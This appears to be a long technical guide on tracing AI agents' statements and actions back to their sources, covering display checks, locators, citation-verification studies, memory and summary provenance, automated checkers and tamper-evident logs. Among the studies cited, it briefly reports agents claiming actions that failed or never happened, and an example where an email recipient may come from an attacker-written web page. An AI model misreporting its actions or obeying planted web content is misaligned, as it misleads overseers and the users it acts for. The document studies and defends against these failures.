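To see how this works, return to the repair quote. Suppose the harness extracted the text and passed only the first five lines to the model. The agent reported a full cost of £1,290 and scheduled the acceptance for 24 March. The insurer's display opens the saved HTML in a browser. The check gives this result:

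| Line | In the context | In the mirror | Flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair quote 5518 | Yes | Yes | |
| £1,240 £980 | Yes | Yes | |
| Accept quote | Yes | Yes | |
| Terms | Yes | Yes | |
| Drying equipment costs £310 extra. | Yes | No | Context only |
| Valid until 21 March 2026. | No | Yes | Mirror only |

The £310 was in the agent's input, and the harness had removed the expiry date. Without the check, the reviewer would probably blame the agent for inventing the figure and ignoring the date. The agent's cost figure was right, and fixing the late acceptance means changing the harness.

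The insurer can fix the display by building it from the five lines in the context, with a note that the harness cut the rest. The display should mark this note as its own text so that the check can ignore it. A second run of the check then produces no flags.

A single score would be a poor substitute for the list. Here four of the five lines on each side match, so the score would be 80%. On a page of 400 lines, the same two differences would give a score of 99.75%, which looks excellent even though the missing line is the expiry date.

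The check also misses differences that aren't in the text. In the browser display, £1,240 is crossed out, but the model received both prices as plain text. The words match, so the software doesn't flag the difference. A display that shows the text the model received, without styling, avoids this problem. For pictures, the software can compare the hash of the displayed file with the hash of the file the harness sent.

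## Connecting each statement and action to its source

Even when a display matches the context, the reviewer may have to search 40 pages to check one figure. The operator can prevent this by linking each statement and action to the exact place it came from. This takes four steps: split the output into checkable parts, give each part a locator (a pointer to the exact place in a snapshot), name the relation between the source and that part, and verify that relation.

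In an invented example, a supplier emails a manufacturer to ask what it will pay for a batch of valves, and the harness starts the manufacturer's purchasing agent. The agent finds a price of £48,000 in a spreadsheet and a contract clause that adds 4%. It calculates 48,000 × 1.04 = 49,920 and replies, "We offer the contract price of £49,920." But six weeks earlier the two companies had replaced that clause with one that adds 2.5%. The right figure was 48,000 × 1.025 = 49,200, so the agent offered £720 too much.

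### Splitting the output

The reply is one sentence, but its figure rests on four statements, and any of them could be wrong:

1. The spreadsheet price is £48,000.
2. The contract adds 4%.
3. £48,000 plus 4% is £49,920.
4. The 4% clause was in force on the day of the offer.

Statement 4 appears nowhere in the reply. Whoever splits the output has to add it, or nobody will check it.

Actions also need to be split into parts, because the values in a single tool call may come from different places. When the agent calls the email tool, it fills in parameters such as the recipient's address and the amount. Wang and colleagues give the example of a log that shows an agent opening a web page and later sending an email. The log doesn't show whether the recipient's address came from the user or from the page, which an attacker may have written. A single link for the whole call would hide that difference,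 so each parameter that matters needs its own link to its source.

Software can do the splitting, but it makes mistakes. In *ProvenanceGuard*, Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026) tested a rule-based splitter on answers from medical agents against a reference list of 263 claims. The splitter found 93.5% of the listed claims, but only 64.4% of the 382 claims it produced matched the list. When a matched claim contained a value such as a date or a dose, the splitter kept the value exactly only 56.3% of the time. A check on the valve offer would be useless if the splitter changed the figure being checked.

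The claim extractor used in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) seems more reliable. The researchers checked 500 extracted claims by hand and found that 96% had the right boundaries and all had the intended meaning. However, checking extracted claims can't reveal how many the extractor missed.

### Locators

A locator's form depends on the content. In the purchase, the price is in cell D14 of the sheet "Valves", and the 4% is in clause 7.2 on page 9 of the contract. For JSON, a locator can be the name of a field and the path to it, and for a screenshot it can be the coordinates of a box.

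The locator should include the snapshot's hash, because cell D14 in the live spreadsheet may contain the price of a different product once someone inserts a row. Storing the words or number found there also lets software confirm that the locator still works.

A link to a whole document is often too vague to expose an error. An investment practitioner who read some of the memos in the study by Luo and colleagues found that the agent had sometimes used the right document but the wrong place in it, for example by swapping two adjacent table rows. A citation of the file would still look correct, but a reader could spot the mistake immediately if the citation identified the row.

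A fact may also appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines this problem in long PDFs, where a test that accepts only one "correct" location marks an agent wrong for citing a valid copy. If the valve price is also on page 2 of a quotation, either locator supports statement 1. But the two places confirm the price independently only if neither was copied from the other. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the same problem on the web, where mirrored pages from one origin can look like several sources.

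### The nine relations

A locator shows where to look but not how the source relates to the statement. Wang and colleagues define nine such relations. The examples come from the valve purchase.

| Relation | When it holds | What establishes it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support | An item's content, taken as true, gives enough reason to accept a claim or take a step | A person or model compares the contents | Cell D14 supports the claim that the spreadsheet price is £48,000 |
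| Contradict | Two contents can't both be true of the same time | A person or model compares the contents | The 2.5% clause contradicts the claim that the contract now adds 4% |
| Invalidate | Later evidence, at least as authoritative, means that nobody should rely on a claim, memory entry or step any longer | The same comparison, plus dates and authority | The 2.5% clause, once a reviewer retrieves it, invalidates that claim |
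| Derive | Someone or something made one content from another, for example by copying, extracting or summarising it | A comparison of the contents, or the agent's own report | £49,920 derives from £48,000 and 4% |
| Trigger | An item or event caused a step to happen at all | The log, if the harness starts the step automatically; otherwise a rerun | The supplier's email triggers the agent's first step |
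| Depend-on | A step would have gone differently without an item or an earlier step | A rerun with that item or step changed or removed | The email call depends on the calculator's result |
| Use | The harness supplied an item to a step | The log | A model call uses the spreadsheet and the contract |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The log | The calculator call generates 49,920 |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one at the same identified place | The version history, or a comparison of successive versions | The 2.5% clause 7.2 updates the 4% clause 7.2 |

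Using, depending on and being triggered by a source are easy to confuse. An agent may use ten passages and depend on only one of them. A trigger makes a step happen, while a source the step depends on affects how it goes. The supplier's question triggered the run, and the 4% clause only changed the amount.

A statement can also derive from a source that doesn't support it. If the agent had misread 4% as 14%, its figure would still derive from the clause, but the clause wouldn't support it. A clause can also support a claim the agent made without opening that clause, because support depends on what the two texts contain, not on what the agent read. Stricter reviewers may require more evidence of support. If clause 7.2 adds its percentage to the "list price", for example, one reviewer may accept cell D14 as the list price while another wants proof. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend setting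 the required strength of support in advance and reporting how often reviewers agree.

A contradiction alone doesn't show which source is right. Suppose a salesperson had emailed the agent a draft clause with a 6% rise. The draft would contradict the signed contract, but it wouldn't invalidate anything because it has less authority.

A more detailed log can't establish most of these relations, so Wang and colleagues conclude that an operator preparing for audits should log each step and spend the rest of its budget on the ability to rerun decisions and on written rules for judging support. They advise against paying for a log of every token. This seems right, since such a log would not make the valve case any clearer.

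### Verifying the links in the price offer

Software can check many links to sources with fixed rules. *Pramana* (2026) proposes that agents state the grounds for each claim in a standard form in their messages. Ordinary code would then check citations and measurements, while inferences and analogies may need a model to evaluate them. MCP currently has no standard field for these grounds, so the operator has to add one.

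In the valve purchase, the software reads £48,000 from cell D14 and 4% from clause 7.2 of the saved contract. It repeats the calculation and gets £49,920, which matches the amount in the email. The reviewer confirms that the cell contains the price the clause applies to. The log shows that the model call used both sources and that the calculator generated the result, and a rerun with another percentage would presumably change the amount in the email. All of these links are genuine, and a display could put a green tick beside each one, but the offer would still be £720 too high.

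The error is in statement 4, which has no link. The old clause can't support that statement, because the clause's wording stays the same after someone replaces it. The evidence of the error is in the manufacturer's contract store, which holds a newer clause 7.2 that replaces the old one. If the agent's search never returned the newer clause, nothing in the trace will reveal the mistake.

The operator can therefore add a check that runs before the email goes out and searches the store for a newer version of each source behind the amount. Here it would find the 2.5% clause and stop the offer. In a later review, the same lookup would let the reviewer mark the agent's 4% claim as invalid and correct the figure to £49,200. The log would show whether the agent ignored the new clause or never received it.

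This works only if both versions have the same identifier. If someone saved the new clause as a separate file called "Amendment 2", the software will find no newer version of clause 7.2. A person or a model then has to match the two versions.

Checking the wording also misses other mismatches. Luo and colleagues compare the company, reporting period, definition, accounting basis, scope, units and source version before they count a passage as supporting or refuting a claim. For the valves, that means checking the supplier, product and date, and whether the price is in pounds and includes tax.

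### Citations the agent writes

Links to sources can come from citations the agent writes, records made while it generates the answer, or a search for matching sources afterwards. Written citations are the easiest to add because the operator only has to ask for them, but they need checking because the agent declares these links itself.

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked such citations in reports by research agents. They gave 14 models a set of 130 questions. A parser paired the sentences in each report with their citations, and other software fetched each cited page. The researchers then measured whether the link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the facts. A language model judged topic and facts, and the researchers calibrated the factual judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts. These are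 five of the results:

| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

These citations nearly always lead to a working page on the right topic, so a reader who clicks on one may look no further. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason not to accept a citation just because its page looks relevant.

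The researchers also varied the maximum number of tool calls from 2 to 150 for two of the models. The share of supported facts fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the other two measures stayed above 92%. The researchers suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many sources.

That is plausible, but the method may account for part of the fall. The parser applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any the agent never meant to attribute to that page. If longer searches led to longer passages between citations, the score would drop even if the agent cited just as carefully. The judge also counted a fact as unsupported when the page didn't mention it or the evidence was uncertain, so these percentages don't show how many statements were false. The software also fetched the pages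 after the agent had finished, and some may have changed by then.

How often a model cites sources is a poor guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models and found no significant relationship between the two (a rank correlation of 0.31, p = 0.54), though six models are too few to rule one out. Still, GPT-5 cited a source in 97.8% of its responses and was 85.0% accurate, while Gemini 3 Pro cited one in 84.7% and was 93.7% accurate.

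### Links made during generation

The harness can instead require the model to link each sentence to its source as it writes. In *TRACER*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to write such links while answering questions about images. The model can call tools, for example to read text in a picture or to calculate. With each sentence of its answer, it writes a record containing a tool call's identifier, the evidence from that call's result, and the sentence's relation to that evidence. The relation is "quotation" if the sentence repeats the evidence, "compression" if it condenses the evidence, and "inference" if it draws a conclusion from it. In the valve case, "The spreadsheet price is £48,000" would be a quotation, and the final offer would be an inference from the calculator's result.

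The model writes these records itself, so they are still declared links until something checks them. Yu and colleagues run four checks: the record has the right format, the tool call took place, the evidence is really in its result, and the evidence supports the sentence in the way the record claims. During training, the model earned this reward:

reward = A × T × (w₀ + w₁ × cited calls ÷ all calls)

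A is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. T is 1 if every record passes every check and 0 if any record fails. The weights w₀ and w₁ set how much the reward depends on efficient tool use. A correct answer with one invented source therefore gets a reward of 0, and an answer that cites three of its five tool calls gets a smaller reward than one that cites all five.

The model was trained and tested on TRACE-Bench, a benchmark built from an existing set of tool-use runs. A model wrote the answers and records, and software discarded examples with a wrong answer or a faulty format. The software then removed each cited piece of evidence in turn and discarded the example if the answer and records stayed the same. Finally, a model judged the remaining examples. Of 23,655 candidates, 14,183 remained, and 2,550 of those formed the test set.

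| Version of Qwen3-VL-8B | Correct answers | Tool calls in the test | Traceability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, no extra training | 26.62% | 5,580 | Not applicable |
| Trained on tool use | 70.94% | 4,949 | Not applicable |
| Trained on tool use with records | 73.56% | 4,034 | 77.53% |
| Full TRACER, with the reward above | 78.23% | 3,486 | 93.61% |

The full version's records also had an F1 score of 90.5%, up from 70.7% before it trained with the reward. Yu and colleagues stress that it beat the best closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools, by 23.80 percentage points. That comparison is weak because their model had trained on more than 10,000 examples from the same benchmark and the closed models are old. The second and third rows are a better test of what the records add, since both versions learned from examples without the reward. The gain there is 2.6 points, with 18% fewer tool calls.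 This suggests that the records don't reduce accuracy and may help a little.

The design has two drawbacks for an operator. The benchmark discards examples in which removing a source left the answer unchanged, so it omits many cases where the same fact appears twice, which are common in business documents. The reward also discourages precautions. An agent that searched for a contract amendment and found none would lose part of its reward unless the answer cited that search, even though the valve purchase needed it.

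The University of Michigan's *Transparency, Provenance, and Trustworthiness* describes agents that write reports on simulations and can't report a number without citing the tool result that produced it. When a number comes from a raw file, extraction and arithmetic tools require a snippet of evidence and check the value against it, so the agent can't do the arithmetic itself. A supervisor also lists in advance which results the report must include, which makes it harder to omit inconvenient ones.

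This is the best of these designs for figures, because software registers each result when the tool returns it, so the link no longer depends on what the agent reports. But the page's claim that the agent "cannot fabricate results" covers less than it seems to. The £49,920 figure would still pass, because a real calculation produced it from real inputs.

### Matching afterwards

If the run produced no links, a person or a program can search the snapshots for passages that fit each statement. This works on old traces and on agents that the operator can't modify. However, the search finds a passage that could support the statement, and the agent may have relied on a different one.

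Identifying the right source is difficult even when it is among the candidates. *ATTRICITE* (2026) trained a small model to recover the missing citation in a scientific passage. The model named the right paper in 32.78% of cases. In one example, the right paper was among the search results, but the model chose an earlier, similar paper in all three runs.

A matching program can also explain its verdict. *SEVA* (Yuan, Nian and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that pairs words in the claim with words in the source and names the type of error: an exaggerated number, a reversed negation, a widened scope, a shifted date, a swapped name or an invention. This is much more useful to a reviewer than a yes or no. The verifier scored an F1 of 69.0 on the main test, against 81.2 for one that gives only a yes or no, but the latter was larger and trained on about eleven times as many examples. Given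 only the old contract, neither could catch the error in the valve offer, because the claim of 4% matches that contract exactly.

Statements about actions can also be checked this way. Maxwell's software compares what an agent claims to have done with receipts from its tools. In a test on 60 live traces, it caught 25 of 26 hazards (96.15%), such as reports of actions that had failed or never happened, but it also flagged 13 of 34 harmless traces (a false-positive rate of 38.24%). About a third of its alarms were therefore false, which a team with a few dozen runs a day could tolerate but one with thousands might not.

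In a study by Luo and colleagues, four AI systems wrote 1,440 investment memos about 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only official filings and related company documents. Two were coding agents, and the other two received the documents in a single model call. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and matched each one against the same documents. Depending on the system, the documents contradicted 1.17% to 1.77% of claims, but 36.94% to 41.11% of memos contained at least one contradicted claim.

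Codex's memos averaged 63 claims each, so although 1.77% of its claims were wrong, 36.94% of its memos contained at least one error. If each of *n* claims had the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or about 68% for a memo of that length. The actual share was lower because the errors were concentrated in fewer memos, with about three in each affected one. Readers can't tell which memos contain errors without checking them.

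People reviewed 200 of the claims the software had marked as contradicted and agreed with it on 188. But the paper leaves the results of its audit of "verified" claims blank, so it doesn't show how many errors the software missed. The software fully verified only 37% to 47% of claims. Another 27% to 42% had support for the main point but not for every detail.

Some errors don't contradict any sentence in the documents. For example, a memo might present something that happened after the reporting period as an established fact, and the software may label it "unverified". The valve offer has the opposite problem, because the software would probably label the 4% as verified if the documents included only the old contract.

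### The right fact from the wrong source

Many checkers pool everything the agent received and check whether any of it supports a claim, which can hide a wrong attribution. Alvarez and colleagues give the example of an answer that cites a patient's chart as evidence that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A clinical trial in the record may support that claim, but the chart doesn't. A pooled check passes the sentence anyway because it accepts support from any source.

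A doctor could easily think that sentence is about this patient rather than the people in the trial. To catch the error, the checker has to determine whether the named source supports the claim.

ProvenanceGuard does this by keeping the results from each source separate. It converts the claim and each passage into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averages the embeddings from each source. It then picks the source whose average is closest to the claim and tests whether that source supports the claim and contains its exact values, such as doses and dates. Finally, it compares this source with the one named in the answer. If no source is named, it compares against a default, which is the patient's record for facts about a patient and the literature for general medical facts.

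The method picked the right source for 85.8% of 260 claims from ordinary medical runs. Alvarez and colleagues then tested it on a harder set of 263 claims from 59 questions, with many sources on the same topic. It picked the right source for 50.3% of these claims, and got both the source and its relation to the claim right for only 22.9%. The hardest cases included charts on the same topic that belonged to the wrong patient, where it picked the right source for 39.2% of claims. Averaging probably makes these cases harder, because two similar charts have similar averages even if they differ on the one fact that matters.

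The 50.3% figure measures the checker's accuracy at finding the source, not how often agents name the wrong one. The study doesn't estimate agents' error rate because its ordinary runs didn't mix patient records with literature. A language model labeled the harder set, whereas human experts had reviewed the labels for the 260 claims.

The study's checker caught all 50 wrong attributions that the researchers planted, but each of them swapped a patient's record with the medical literature, and those two sources are easy to tell apart. On the harder set, the checker scored an F1 of 0.846 for blocking bad claims, but it also blocked all 59 complete answers on the first pass, so an operator who used it to decide which answers to review would have to review every one.

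The two versions of clause 7.2 pose the same problem as two similar charts. Their wording may be identical apart from one number, so a program that matches by meaning could easily attach the offer to the wrong version. The harness doesn't need to infer the source, because it put the file into the context itself. If it keeps the file's identifier and version with the text, the reviewer can see that the 4% came from the old contract, and software can look up what replaced it.

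## Keeping sources attached through memory, summaries and handoffs

The harness can keep a file's identifier next to the file's text, but that gets harder once a model rewrites the text. Agents do this often, when they summarise long conversations to make room, save notes for later sessions, send messages to other agents or merge several results into one. Each rewrite loses the link to the source unless the software attaches the identifier to the new text.

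### One customer fact in four steps

In this invented example, a customer mentions her loft pipes in a January 2026 chat with her insurer's renewals agent. In March one of them bursts, and her policy pays only if the pipes were insulated.

| Step | Text | What disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | "I think my brother put insulation on the loft pipes last autumn." | Nothing |
| 1. Summary of the chat | Customer says the loft pipes have insulation, since last autumn | "I think", the brother, and the link to the message |
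| 2. Note saved to memory | Loft pipes have insulation (autumn 2025) | The customer |
| 3. Message to the claims agent | Our records show that the loft pipes have insulation | The link to the memory note |
| 4. Merged result | Two agents confirm that the pipes have insulation | The fact that both agents read the same note |

The locator disappears at step 1, but the summary still shows whom to ask. From step 2 on, nobody can tell from the text that this was a customer's guess. Steps 3 and 4 add wording that suggests someone checked it, though nobody did. If the insurer saved every context, a reviewer could still find the January message, but would look for it only if something made them doubt the note.

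### Summaries that mix facts with plans

Compaction replaces an agent's older history with a summary. *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) lists Claude Code, Codex, LangChain and LlamaIndex among the tools that have a model write the summary.

Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to record decisions or next steps as well as facts. They then analysed 667 summaries from OpenClaw, one of these systems, written while an agent worked on tasks in simulated apps. They used a model to classify whether each of the 26,881 entries came from either a tool's output or the previous summary. By this classification, 3.4% of exact identifiers had neither source, compared with 67.7% of open to-dos and 86.1% of pending user requests.

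The last two figures overstate the problem. The user's instructions didn't count as a source, because the agent still has them after compaction, so an entry that correctly repeated a request could be counted as unsupported. The judge also tended to miss support that was there.

The failed runs are better evidence. Min and Chen traced 35 of them and found that in 29, the action that made the run fail carried out a specific entry in the agent's summary. Of those entries, 22 had no support in any tool output and 3 contradicted one. In one task, the user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summary shortened this to sending "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. Agents in successful runs follow their summaries too, so the traces don't prove that the summaries caused all 29 failures.

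Their remedy is to check every entry after each compaction and delete those without a source. This takes one extra model request each time. It raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. One check per run isn't enough, because the summariser keeps writing new unsupported entries. The method also accepts the previous summary as a source, so a guess that gets through once can later count as its own evidence. For an audit, each entry should link back to the original tool output or message.

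Saved copies of earlier contexts help reviewers but may not help the agent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that giving agents a file with the full context from before each compaction didn't consistently improve their performance over ordinary summaries.

### Notes that turn a remark into a fact

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that use a model to turn conversations into stored facts. Kwon gave them a casual remark that someone called Alice had become an administrator, and both stored it as a plain fact in all five phrasings tried. A simpler store that kept each message word for word preserved the doubt.

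A note can also become false without anyone tampering with it. In another test, Alice had been an administrator but later lost that access. When the conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated their notes, and an access-control agent made no mistakes. When the change happened outside the conversation, the old note stayed, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

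Kwon then gave five models the same false claim in different words. When it was stated flatly, the models wrongly granted 81% of requests. Adding "a user states" made no difference for four of the models, and adding a forged reference to a "system of record" made no difference for any. Adding "probably" cut the rate to between 0% and 40%, but four models treated "reportedly" like a plain fact. In a related test, an "unverified" tag lowered the rate of wrong grants from 72% to between 28% and 52%, depending on the model.

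The scenarios were constructed and several of the models are old, so the percentages don't predict what a deployed agent would do. But they suggest that showing a model where a claim came from may not make the model handle that claim carefully, so software or a person has to act on the source label.

Two changes helped more. When Kwon told the memory product to keep the speaker's doubt in the sentence itself, wrong grants fell from 45% to 10%, but the share of requests the agent passed to a person rose from 35% to 70%. Letting the agent check a staff directory as a second source eliminated wrong grants without any referrals. The directory was always right in this test, but a real one may not be.

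### Does a tool result carry more authority?

When an agent looks up a saved note, the note comes back as a tool result, often with a record number and a timestamp, so even an agent's earlier guess looks like something the agent found. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) reports three studies from August 2026 that tested whether this format changes what Claude Opus 5 does.

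The task was artificial. The model had to give the colour code for a named item (AMBER, ORCHID or SABLE) or abstain. Bronder planted a wrong code in different parts of the conversation and counted how often the model repeated it.

| Study | Where the wrong code appeared | How often the model gave it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (9 August) | Nowhere | 0 of 24 |
| 1 | An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 22 |
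| 1 | A tool result | 14 of 24 |
| 1 | A tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 |
| 2 (13 August) | An earlier message from the assistant | 0 of 24 |
| 2 | A tool result | 7 of 24 |
| 3 (14 August) | A tool result | 57 of 60 |
| 3 | Ordinary text | 60 of 60 |

Study 1 was exploratory. Study 2 checked the largest difference from Study 1 using a test fixed in advance and found it again (p = 0.0047), although the rate for tool results had halved in four days for unknown reasons.

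Study 3 made the comparison fairer by having the user announce two records, one in a tool result and one in ordinary text, that both arrived in the same final message. The tool result did no better than the text (p = 1 in the planned test for an advantage). This shows that a claim doesn't need to arrive as a tool result to be believed, so a guess pasted into a message between agents could do just as much harm. It doesn't show that the two are equally persuasive, because the text had already reached the maximum and the tool result couldn't have beaten it.

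The "unchecked" label didn't reduce errors either. When the planted code was correct, the model gave it in 11 of 12 trials with the plain tool result but only 3 of 12 with the labelled one. Bronder added the label and nine other fields at the same time, so the study can't show which of them caused the drop.

In a separate run, the model could check the code without penalty, using a tool that was always correct. It did so in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code. In the three main studies, the model could not know that the planted code was wrong, so repeating it may simply have been a sensible way to complete the task. The results also cover only one model and one kind of task.

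### How one guess becomes two confirmations

Suppose the insurer thinks the loft pipes were as likely to have insulation as not, and that a report of insulation is four times as likely if they had it as if they didn't. One report gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Two independent reports give 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability should stay at 80%, but an agent that counts both will put it at about 94%.

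A system in a network that exchanges estimates can receive its own estimate back inside another system's and count it twice. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites work on this problem from 2003. Language models make the repetition harder to notice because they can reword one claim in many ways.

Adding a reviewer may not help. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when they took a majority vote and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their reports. Software can catch the simplest cases of reports sharing a source by following their source identifiers. If two reports lead to the customer's January message, they count as one.

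### Automated checks that lose the source

Some operators have a model check each value an agent puts into a tool call, such as the vehicle ID in a car booking. To save space, they often give the checker only part of the history. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of leaving out the part that contains the value's source.

The controlled test used 257 requests in which the correct value was moved into a list of eight entries returned by an earlier tool. The checker saw only the first 1,000 characters. A wrong value was always visible near the top, while the correct one was either second or last, and the last entry was beyond the cut. The score, AUROC, is the chance that the checker rates a correct value above a wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

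| What the checkers saw | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Correct value visible | 91.89% to 99.88% |
| Correct value cut off | 39.80% to 49.03% |
| Full history restored (three of the four checkers) | 98.39% to 99.86% |

The checkers usually ranked the visible wrong value above the hidden correct one. When only these two values were compared, the correct value scored only 26.71% to 39.88%.

The effect was smaller on ordinary financial queries. For 167 correct values, the researchers restored either the missing step that contained the source or an unrelated step of the same kind. Restoring the source step raised the average rating by 6.30 to 14.29 points more than restoring the unrelated one.

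Restoring text didn't always help. When nothing in the history matched the correct value, for instance because the agent had to infer it, restoring the full history improved none of the three checkers and made two of them worse. Some correct values were defaults from the tool's description, which the checkers could already see, and repeating the default changed acceptance by at most 6.18 points.

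As a remedy, Ma and colleagues have another model read the full history, without seeing the proposed value, and write a reference stating what the value should be and where it comes from. In the test with the hidden source, these references brought all four checkers to at least 98.40%. When the correct value was already visible, they added less than one point for three checkers and 7.52 points for the fourth. Each reference took an average of 2.4 to 7.3 seconds to write on one graphics processor, while the checkers took about a tenth of a second or less.

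The checkers also rely too heavily on these references. When the researchers put a wrong value in a reference, acceptance of correct values fell by 15 to 57 points on two of the three benchmarks. The researchers tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters and two specialised scoring models, so the strongest current models may do better. An operator should save each reference with the checker's verdict so that a reviewer can see what the verdict was based on.

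### Remedies and their costs

The harness gives every message and tool result an identifier, and each summary or note must list the identifiers it draws on, so that the links to sources survive each rewrite. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) describes a memory store in which every claim must link to at least one word-for-word passage. *Remembering Through Change* (2026) proves that such links can survive additions and updates if each change keeps valid identifiers and the archive keeps the originals. The proof doesn't show that the stored claims are true.

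This requires an archive that lasts as long as the memory does. The links may also be wrong, because the model that writes the summary usually declares which identifiers belong to it. Software should at least check that each cited passage exists and contains any names or numbers in the claim.

**Memory entries with an origin and an expiry date.** Wang and colleagues recommend storing the type of source, the time, the agent that wrote the entry, the evidence, what the agent did to it, the confidence and later changes. The insurer's note could look like this:

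| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Content | Customer thinks her brother put insulation on the loft pipes in autumn 2025 |
| Status | Customer's statement, not checked |
| Source | Chat of 12 January 2026, message 14 |
| Author | Renewals agent, from its summary of the chat |
| Expiry | 12 January 2027, or sooner if she makes a claim |

Updates should add a new version instead of overwriting the old one. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), which proposes a memory that works this way, lists mem0's provenance as "lost on update". If the harness also logs every lookup, the insurer can find all the decisions that used a note it later learns was wrong. Short expiry dates mean more repeat checks and more questions to customers, while long ones leave old facts in use.

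An agent can send locators with its summary so the receiving agent can open the originals. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents passed on each claim with its support status, source, evidence and history. Over five stages, they added fewer unsupported claims than agents that passed only text. The method doesn't check whether claims are true or stop false ones. Messages also get longer, and the receiving agent needs permission to open the originals.

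Microsoft's *Data Provenance Model for AI Agents*, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, describes a record for each piece of data that lists its source, hash, sensitivity, expiry date and any transformation. When one agent sends a summary to another, the summary gets a new record that contains the identifier of the old one. Software can use these records while the agent is running, for example to block restricted data or to ask a person to approve a reply that contains personal details.

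As of June 2026, Microsoft listed the sensitivity labels and the rules that use them as shipped, but listed the linked chain of records as planned. A customer could stop an agent from forwarding restricted data but would have to build its own trail back to the source.

### What happens to labels when sources combine

Each kind of label needs its own rule. Suppose an agent combines the customer's note with a public weather report and concludes that her insulated pipes froze in March.

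| Label | Customer's note | Weather report | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Confidential | Public | Confidential | Keep the strictest |
| Expiry | 12 January 2027 | None | 12 January 2027 | Keep the earliest |
| Reliability | Low | High | Low | Keep the lowest |
| Source | Message 14 | Report address | Both | Keep all |

The reliability rule applies here because the conclusion needs both sources. Two sources that separately support the same claim may justify more trust. *Grading the Narrators* (2026), which borrows from Islamic scholars' grading of the chains of people who passed on a saying, rates each chain by its weakest link. It allows a higher grade only if the chains share no intermediary and at least one is already good enough. The insurer's "two agents" both relied on the same note, so their agreement does not raise the grade.

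Strict rules can make labels less useful over time. In Microsoft's design, a session's sensitivity can rise but never fall, so an agent that opens one confidential record must treat the rest of the session as confidential, even if the next question is about opening hours. Starting a new session for each customer limits this effect. Source lists can also become less useful, as when a summary lists 40 sources for one paragraph and a reviewer can't easily tell which ones matter. Attaching sources to each sentence fixes that, but Wang and colleagues note that labels are still hard to track once a model has summarised or paraphrased the text.

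## Storing the records: integrity, privacy and legal duties

Source labels are only as reliable as the operator's storage. An employee who can edit the note about the loft pipes can also edit its source and date. If a regulator or the customer's lawyer checks the record after a dispute, they have no reason to assume that nobody at the insurer changed it.

### Three levels of assurance

Wang and colleagues distinguish three levels of protection: logged, tamper-evident and attested. They don't specify the details of attestation, so the last row of this table follows *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026). In that paper, attestation can range from a component's own signature to independently checked evidence about the machine.

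| Level | What the operator does | What an outside checker can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Logged | Writes records to ordinary storage | Nothing, unless they trust everyone who could edit the records |
| Tamper-evident | Links the records by hash and gives the latest hash to someone else | Nobody changed the records after that hash left the operator |
| Attested | Adds signed evidence of which component wrote a record and, at best, what software it was running | The record came from that component in that configuration |

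An ordinary log is fine for debugging, where the people who read the records also produce them. Auditors usually read records that other people produced, but Wang and colleagues found no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation in the published descriptions of the tracing systems they reviewed, which include PROV-AGENT and AgentTrace. Some of these systems may have protections that their papers don't mention, and the survey didn't cover every product. For example, a draft of Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* includes an audit log whose entries are linked by hashes. Still, a buyer should assume that a trace lacks these protections until the vendor shows otherwise.

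### A chain of three records

The usual way to make a log tamper-evident is a hash chain, in which each record contains the hash of the one before it. Real systems use SHA-256, which is impractical to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy hash. Each record's hash is the remainder when its amount plus ten times the previous record's hash is divided by 997.

The records come from the valve purchase, in which the agent offered £49,920 instead of £49,200.

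| Record | Event | Amount | Previous hash | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads the spreadsheet price | 48,000 | None (0) | 48,000 = 48 × 997 + 144 | 144 |
| 2 | Calculator adds 4% | 49,920 | 144 | 49,920 + 1,440 = 51,360 = 51 × 997 + 513 | 513 |
| 3 | Agent emails the offer | 49,920 | 513 | 49,920 + 5,130 = 55,050 = 55 × 997 + 215 | 215 |

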